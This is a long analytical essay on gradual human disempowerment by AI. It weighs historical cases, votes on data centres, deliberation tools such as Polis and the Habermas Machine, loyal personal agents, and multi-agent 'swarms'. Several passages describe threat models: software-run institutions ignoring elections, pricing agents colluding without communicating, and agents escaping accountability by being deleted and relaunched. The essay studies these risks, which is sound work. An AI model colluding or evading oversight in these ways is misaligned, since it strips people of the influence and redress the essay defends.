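Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. The cotton planters of the American South could not have managed without the people they enslaved. Qatar depends on foreign workers, who make up most of its population, yet it gives them far fewer rights than its citizens, whose work it needs much less. After slavery ended, Southern landowners still relied on Black labour, but that did not protect Black citizens' votes. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a constitution designed to exclude them.

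Being needed helps people when they can refuse to cooperate, but slaves and migrant workers face severe penalties for refusing. So the second claim should be that institutions respond to people who can withhold something important.

People have also won rights when they had little to withhold. In 1893 New Zealand gave women the vote after nearly a quarter of its adult women of European descent had signed a petition. No war or labour shortage had made the government suddenly depend on them. Britain fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better, because Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War.

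Pensions are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. Governments spend enormous sums on people who have stopped working, but those people still vote. In the 2024 US election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Pensions also matter to workers, who expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents. When Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped to win workers away from socialism.

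Disability rights are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. A 1975 US law gave every disabled child a right to free schooling. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the law covered a boy whose disabilities were so severe that his school district believed he could not benefit from education. Nobody expected the boy to pay taxes or join the army. Congress and the court protected him because people had come to believe that children like him mattered, and because disabled people and their families had campaigned for years.

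Nazi Germany considered disabled people useless. It murdered tens of thousands of them in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its propaganda complained about the cost of feeding them. Hitler officially halted these killings after public protests, notably by a Catholic bishop, though doctors went on killing patients by other means. Hitler could not easily ignore the protests because he needed the public's support for the war.

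These cases show that conscience and law can protect people whom nobody needs. But the boy's parents, his lawyers and the judges lived in a society that could not function without people like them. No case shows what happens when almost everyone is in the boy's position and nobody's cooperation matters. The third claim is therefore plausible but untested. Kulveit and colleagues have found a real source of people's influence, but they haven't shown that the other sources would fail without it.

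### Could ownership and votes keep their force?

People who lose their jobs to AI might live on shares in the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would preserve these people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned most of the land when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocracy's decline was slow, though. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, and some of its families are still very rich. People whose assets are becoming less important may lose influence slowly enough to invest in whatever is replacing them.

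A bigger problem is that most people own very little. The poorer half of American households holds about 1% of the country's shares. Norway's public fund, which invests the country's oil money on behalf of its citizens, shows that a government can spread ownership more widely. But shares cannot protect people from a government that has stopped answering to them, because owners rely on courts and police to enforce their claims. Russian landlords, for example, lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution.

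Voters can protect ownership, and they could also tax AI companies heavily or ban AI from some jobs. But someone has to enforce what they decide. In March 1920, rebel soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants refused to obey it, the central bank refused to give it money, and a general strike stopped the trains. The rebels gave up within a week. If software had run the ministries, the bank and the railways, and the rebels had controlled the software, the elected government might not have returned.

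Votes could therefore lose their force without anyone abolishing elections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Louisiana's Black citizens were in this position after 1904. The US Constitution still barred states from denying them the vote on account of race, but it took another 60 years of campaigning and a federal law to make that right effective.

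However, votes are most likely to fail when someone who controls the automated offices and forces wants to ignore an election. A country that automated its economy but kept people in its courts, army and election offices would be much safer. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between states would push governments to automate these too. That is plausible for armies, but having people count ballots doesn't weaken a country in war.

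### How losses spread, and how people stop them

Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry to show how a loss of alignment in one system can spread to others. For decades the industry spent some of its profits on lobbying and advertising that influenced both the law and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to oppose regulation and so earn more.

Attempts to fix one system may also put more strain on another. If the government in the example uses its AI taxes to pay every citizen an income, people can keep buying what they want, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulation, and a bad government could abuse that power.

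But the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about 10% now. Doctors published the evidence, governments raised taxes and banned advertising, and courts made tobacco companies pay. So influence can also spread from a healthy system to a sick one, though in this case it took decades.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this a general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and that society in their scenario slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people merely adapt to it.

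People are unlikely to be so passive, since workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. People whose jobs depend on AI might form a bloc against the displaced workers. The result could differ between Europe, China and the United States, because their laws and institutions differ.

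Jedlička also suggests that people could react before the technology arrives. If enough of them believe that AI is about to transform society, they may force companies to change how they develop it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", and points out that a prediction of disaster can turn out false because it frightens people into preventing the disaster.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents competition and profit as driving events more than technology does, and it says that people can still intervene. But it gives organised resistance very little space, and mostly assumes that AI policing would suppress it.

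Resistance also often fails. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mill owners kept their machines. The Swing rioters had more success. The government transported hundreds of them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

The disagreement is largely about timing. The Hollywood writers won because the studios could not yet replace them. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, if AI did most of the work, a strike would put little pressure on employers and governments. People who acted while they were still needed could win legal protections, and the scenario might never get much further.

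### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans had a chance to resist data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on restricting them. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that voters went against data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several of its towns banned data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra checks on industrial projects.

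Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that restrictions on data centers in several Ohio towns passed with around 70% of the vote or more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction.

In the national elections held on the same day, campaign groups for AI and cryptocurrency spent $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that, in the races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates. This counts against the fifth claim, at least for now, because the companies had economic power but mostly failed to turn it into political power. However, the industry's main campaign group opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, and he lost his primary for Congress.

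Even before the election, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. It blocked or delayed another 45 worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These figures combine cancelled projects with postponed ones, and a company blocked in one town can often build in another.

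The votes are good evidence for Jedlička's view that people will not simply watch, but much weaker evidence that they can stop gradual disempowerment. Trapnell lists worries about electricity, water, land and noise, which are reasons to want a data centre somewhere else. Someone who votes against one may still use an AI assistant that runs on computers in another state. Some of the measures were also only advisory.

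More importantly, the votes took place while people still had the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Towns depend on their residents' taxes, and the officials who will enforce the bans are people. The votes would be far more reassuring if they had taken place in a country where AI already did most of the work.

### Can anyone measure human influence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, such as AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. They report no results for any of these measures. There seems to be no accepted measure for a whole society.

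Deciding what to measure is part of the difficulty. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that one group can have control while another has lost it, so a single score for humanity could hide these differences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a 0-to-1 scale of human agency only as shorthand and acknowledges that this leaves open how influence is distributed.

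The closest thing to a direct measure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs of distorted beliefs and actions in people's chats with Claude. These signs concern single users, but they suggest how such effects could add up. If people working with AI produce work that departs from their own values, and still outcompete people working without it, a growing share of the economy and culture will depart from human values. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

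To measure ordinary people's influence on government, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 US policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with opinion surveys. Once they allowed for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups, average citizens' opinions had almost no separate effect on what the government did. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually agree, and that when they disagree, the rich win only about 53% of the time.

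Even by the critics' figures, people had less influence than the first claim suggests, at a time when the economy and the state needed nearly all of them. Repeating the comparison every few years could show whether public opinion loses its effect as taxes on wages provide a smaller share of government revenue.

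## Can people act together on a large scale without being absorbed?

Voters can remove a government together, but their ballots don't record their reasons. A family deciding where to live can spend an evening discussing everyone's reasons, but a million people cannot. *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, from the book *Plurality*, treats this as a trade-off between the depth of cooperation and its breadth. Markets connect billions of strangers by reducing most of what they tell each other to a price, while close friends share far more, but only in small groups. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, who led the book, hope that software can give large groups some of the depth of small ones.

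They call their approach Plurality, meaning cooperation between people who remain different. They also warn that people who work together across their differences often lose some of those differences. Global trade, for instance, has given many cities a wider choice of food while arguably making the cities more alike. Two tests for subordination are especially useful for judging such designs: whether members can change the rules, and how hard it is for them to leave.

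Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts Plurality with two rivals in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). Technocrats would let AI and a small elite run the economy and give everyone an income. Libertarians would protect people mainly through their right to leave. Plurality relies more on voice, but Tang's "fork-and-merge" method also uses a small kind of exit. Members of g0v, a network of Taiwanese volunteers, built their own versions of government websites at addresses that replaced "gov" with "g0v". When some of these became popular, ministries copied them into the official sites. Hirschman worried that an organisation's best critics would leave it, but these critics left only temporarily, to build something the government could use.

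### How Polis looks for agreement

Weyl and Tang's best-known example is Polis, a free online program for consulting large numbers of people. An organiser asks a question, and participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They cannot reply to one another, which makes it hard to start a quarrel.

According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), the software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and estimates the missing votes, because hardly anyone votes on everything. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two main directions in which people's votes differ, and draws a map from them. People who vote alike appear close together, and the software sorts them into groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that it tries every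 number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

Polis can then pick out statements that all the groups are likely to support, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds one to the number who agreed and two to the number who voted, then divides the first total by the second. It multiplies the groups' results together. These additions keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose 100 people, split into groups of 80 and 20, all vote on three statements about ride-sharing.

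| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a car should be free to carry passengers | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 0.13 |
| Every driver should have insurance for passengers | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Passengers should arrive safely | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.94 |

An ordinary vote would put the first statement ahead of the second, even though almost everyone in the smaller group rejects it. Polis puts the insurance statement well ahead, but it gives its highest score to a statement that helps nobody decide anything. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) raises this problem and suggests considering how much an issue matters to the debate as well as how many people agree.

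The scores also depend on how the software divides people into groups. If it had put all 100 people in one group, the first statement would have scored 0.79 and the insurance statement 0.70. So a minority has this protection only if the software treats it as a separate group. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* doubts that the standard grouping rule suits this purpose, and points to alternatives designed to represent people more fairly. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) explains how the makers of BCause, another discussion platform, tried to keep minority positions visible on its map even when they fit no large cluster.

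Participants control what they write and how they vote, but the organiser chooses the question and the developers choose the formula. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), which examines 119 Polis conversations, treats all three as shaping the result. Anyone can copy the code and change the formula, but few people would know what to change, and running a copy does not ensure that a minister will read the results.

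### What Taiwan did about Uber

In 2015 Taiwan's government wanted help deciding what to do about Uber, many of whose drivers had no taxi licence. It turned to g0v, whose volunteers had launched vTaiwan, a consultation process modelled on a project at Cornell University, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.

Participants on Polis split into two similarly sized groups. One wanted the authorities to act against Uber, and the other preferred Uber to ordinary taxis. People then began to write statements that might win support from the other group. By the end, according to Polis's developers, 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to push taxi companies to match Uber's quality.

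The points of agreement became the agenda for a public meeting that August between Uber, its critics, the taxi industry and officials. The transport ministry's representative said he had come to listen as well as to give the official view (transcript on archive.tw, 2015). Tang later said the parties agreed to be bound by what they said there, and that nobody was surprised when the government ratified the result in August 2016. Taxi companies adopted Uber's way of dispatching cars, and Uber could operate legally in Taipei.

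Taiwan's government had promised to follow the consensus that vTaiwan participants reached on Polis or explain why it would not. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* therefore overstates the commitment when it reproduces an article claiming that vTaiwan used Polis "in a binding manner". In Bovens's terms, the government owed participants an explanation, but they could not impose consequences if they found it poor.

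Events after the consultation show how much freedom the government kept. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Uber suspended its service for two months and returned with licensed rental cars. In 2019 the transport ministry proposed restricting those too. In *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules*, Uber complains that the ministry consulted the taxi industry but left out rental-car drivers, customers and companies like Uber. Uber had a stake in the outcome, and heavy fines for unlicensed drivers are compatible with a consensus that everyone should follow similar rules. But its complaint identifies a real weakness: the government decided each time whom to consult.

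The consultation was voluntary, and people could leave by closing a browser. This gave them little protection, because a taxi driver who ignored the consultation still had to live with the law. Polis helped people find out what they agreed on without giving up their differences, but their power to make the government act on that agreement still came from elections.

### Counting supporters as well as money

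Plurality's supporters also want groups to be able to pay for things together without first agreeing on a plan. Buterin, Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig invented a method for this called quadratic funding. People give money to projects they like, and a central fund adds enough that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations.

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100. Squaring that sum gives $10,000, so the fund adds $9,900 to the $100 donated. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, which squares to $100, so the fund adds nothing. A project that many people value a little therefore gets much more from the fund than one backed by a single rich donor.

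The method works only if donors act independently. If two people set up a sham project and each give it $10,000, the project receives $40,000 and they profit by $20,000. They could make more by giving more, until the fund ran out. Buterin has worked on a version that limits what any pair of donors can gain.

Gitcoin Grants, which used quadratic funding to support work on Ethereum, ran into another problem. Some of the highest earners in one round were Twitter influencers, whom many donors thought useless or worse. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it, but many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to deal with harm than to reward good work. This is a serious limit, because people like the fish farmers need to stop each other from doing harm.

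Donors can leave such a scheme by keeping their money. Whoever supplies the central fund usually has the most say over its rules.

### An AI that drafts the compromise

Polis can only rank statements that people have already written. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that fair discussion could make collective decisions legitimate.

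People in groups of about five each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted a range of statements for the group, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and showed the group the highest-ranked drafts. Members criticised the leading draft, the system revised it, and the group chose a final version.

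The whole study involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also included criticisms from the minority. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the machine might not have done better than a professional mediator. Group members never talked to each other directly, and the machine didn't check whether what they wrote was true.

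Later tests have been less encouraging. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, and they expected it to be worse. The same year, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, including Bakker, had 18 language models summarise the opinions of large groups and found that the models tended to under-represent minority views. These summaries did not go through the rounds of ranking and criticism that may have protected minorities in the earlier experiment.

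Those rounds give people some control by letting them reject a draft that misstates their views. But people cannot change how the system predicts their preferences, and an organiser who trusts the predictions may see little reason to keep asking them. A council could then publish a compromise that its residents would probably accept but had no part in making. Unlike participants in an experiment, those residents could not opt out of the council's policy.

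### Agents that owe loyalty to their users

People might also keep control in large systems by having software act for each of them separately. The software can compare thousands of offers, write to a landlord or negotiate a price. A solicitor or estate agent who does this for a client usually has a legal duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first, disclosing conflicts of interest, keeping confidences and taking no secret profit. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data.

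Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a quiet hotel for at most $200. One suitable hotel charges $150, and another charges $180 and pays the agent's maker a $20 commission. A loyal agent would recommend the $150 hotel unless she had her own reasons to prefer the other. It would not tell either hotel that she was willing to pay $200. Its maker would have to disclose any commission, let her see what the agent had done in her name, and let her take her records to a rival. If she could not afford the trip, loyalty to her considered interests might also require the agent to tell her so.

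This is a lot to ask of a company whose users aren't the ones paying it. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind on the grounds that company directors already owe loyalty to their shareholders. If a company makes its money from advertising, its shareholders' interests will often conflict with its users'. The duty would therefore have to rule out some ways of making money, just as the law forbids a trustee to sell her own property to the trust.

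Personal agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots, open since 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects (Fortune, "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half (CNA, "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", October 2026).

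Subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to please its subscribers but not a duty of loyalty to them, and OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Meta's conflict of interest is larger, since it earns nearly all its revenue from advertisers. Neither fact proves that Dots or Muse favours a paying seller, but a user would find it very hard to tell, just as the driver on the sold route had no reason to suspect her app. Both companies can also change how their agents behave. A user can cancel, but leaving becomes more inconvenient as the agent takes over her accounts and learns her habits.

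Even a perfectly loyal agent may serve its user badly if the other side has a better one. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 people at Anthropic. Some runs randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model, and those with the stronger one got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. The people with weaker agents didn't notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. If better agents cost more, a duty of loyalty could still leave poorer people losing money in every negotiation without knowing it.

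### Technologies that favour defence

People who fear epidemics, hackers or invasion may accept a very powerful protector. Vitalik Buterin wants to make such protectors less necessary by developing technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes at length from his essay on this idea, which he calls "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

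Buterin would move money and engineers' time towards things like vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. If this works, people become safer without having to hand more power to a government or company. He cites Switzerland as a place that is hard to invade and has a free and unusually decentralised government.

AI makes Buterin more worried about centralized power. OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let a board of five people control a country. He also doubts that competition among many AI systems would prevent this, because the strongest might improve itself and leave the others behind. He prefers tools that extend people's thinking, perhaps eventually by connecting computers to their brains, and he wants open-source developers to lead this work.

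Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, admires the essay but doubts that such tools would leave most people in charge. He expects technology to put control "in the hands of the toolmakers", even when the code is open. He could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but in practice he takes what he is given. He considers the reply that a future AI could rewrite it for him, but answers that describing exactly what one wants is a rare skill. Now that AI can do much of the programming, this is the more important part of his objection.

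Nielsen underrates how much the right to copy software helps people who can't program. If a browser's makers start to abuse their users, other programmers can release a better version, and anyone can switch to it in a few minutes. This protection depends on switching being easy. Someone with a computer connected to her brain might need surgery to switch, and an open licence would do little to help her if nobody maintained a safe alternative.

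Buterin says the pursuit of profit will not produce the right technologies, but he does not explain how to change the market so that it will. Nielsen points out that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, so investors have too little reason to pay for defensive technologies. Such technologies are also hard to identify, since many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive.

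Nielsen worries most that there may be "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to destroy civilisation that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks the only protection would be not knowing them. Keeping such knowledge from everyone would probably take the kind of central control that Buterin hopes to avoid.

### Is superintelligence already here?

Weyl thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. In Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gives corporations, democracies and religions as examples, because they can do things no one can do alone. He argues that engineers who build AI as something separate from people make it less useful and more dangerous, since it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. He prefers the model of Japanese factories after the Second World War, which gave workers selected information about the whole production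 process so that they could improve their own part of it.

Weyl also thinks that a group's intelligence depends on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, all the townspeople can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it only after a child laughs in public. Columbia University's account of his December 2025 lecture mentions Community Notes, which adds a note to a social media post only when people with different views rate the note as helpful. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further by labeling posts with the communities that accept them or disagree about them. Communities could also pay to make the content they value more prominent. That would give richer communities more influence, although the proposal includes support for communities that platforms serve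 badly.

Groups can do what individuals cannot, but we cannot infer from this whom they serve. The factory workers Weyl admires made better cars, while other people decided what to do with the profits. Calling both human organizations and AI systems "superintelligence" also makes the problem of restraining AI look more familiar than it is. People have had centuries to learn how to restrain companies and states, with mixed success, and an AI system might not depend on human members as those organizations do.

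Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) apply a similar idea to the future in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays for Google DeepMind. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would be part of these societies and would have to learn to govern them. In *What comes after AGI?*, another essay from the institute, Genewein (2026) lists better coordination among agents as only one of four routes to superintelligence, along with larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself.

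Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) conclude in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single giant mind is "almost certainly wrong". They report that models trained only to reason accurately begin to produce something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different perspectives. Amplifying this debate made the models more accurate. Agents can also copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

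The evidence does not support so much confidence. The voices in a debate inside one model are about as independent as a novelist's characters, because one company owns the model and can change all of them at once. Thousands of copies working together might be very capable and still be under a single owner's control.

Evans and colleagues propose dividing power through institutions for agents, with defined rules and roles, just as a court has a judge and a jury regardless of who fills those roles. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's. People would keep roles in these institutions. This is more promising than hoping every agent will be good, and it has something in common with Ostrom's principles. But Ostrom's successful communities usually let most users take part in changing the rules, and Evans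 and colleagues say much less about how ordinary people would do this.

In their own history, they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they say the system was more intelligent than he was. The scribe may have been content, but he could hardly have contested a system he did not understand. If it matters little who fills a role, a person who objects is also easier to replace. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, accepts that a person or an AI may fill a role equally well, but insists that a named person must answer for the whole system.

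### When well-behaved agents are not enough

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, worry about how AI agents will behave when many of them interact. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with all the fish. Next time, fewer captains will turn back. AI agents could face the same choice without the fines and reputations that restrain captains, a situation Bariach and Law call a digital state of nature. Training each agent to behave well would not be enough, because careless agents would outcompete careful ones.

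This is the problem of the polluted lake, and the remedies are similar, but some would be harder to apply. A captain who ignores the warning has to come back to the same harbour, whereas the owner of a badly behaved agent could delete it and start another under a new name. Agents also act much faster than an inspector can read their messages. Bariach and Law therefore want people to put as much effort into the rules and incentives under which agents interact as into training each agent.

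Collectives of agents can also go wrong even when no member is careless. Baronchelli describes simulated markets in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, as did agents built on language models. In his own experiment, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. The population developed a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference individually, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

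A duty of loyalty would not solve this, because nobody has authorised the standard prices and terms that emerge from millions of deals, even though each user may have authorised her own agent to make one. Baronchelli expects that a few large platforms will govern their own agents strictly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He would divide the necessary powers among several institutions, and asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome could reach someone with the authority to put it right.

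Leaving would also be difficult. A woman who dismisses her own agent will still face prices and conventions that other people's agents have settled on. Baronchelli also reports a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants choosing between similar products or academic papers favoured AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. If employers let such assistants read job applications, an applicant who writes her own letter may lose to someone who had an agent write theirs.
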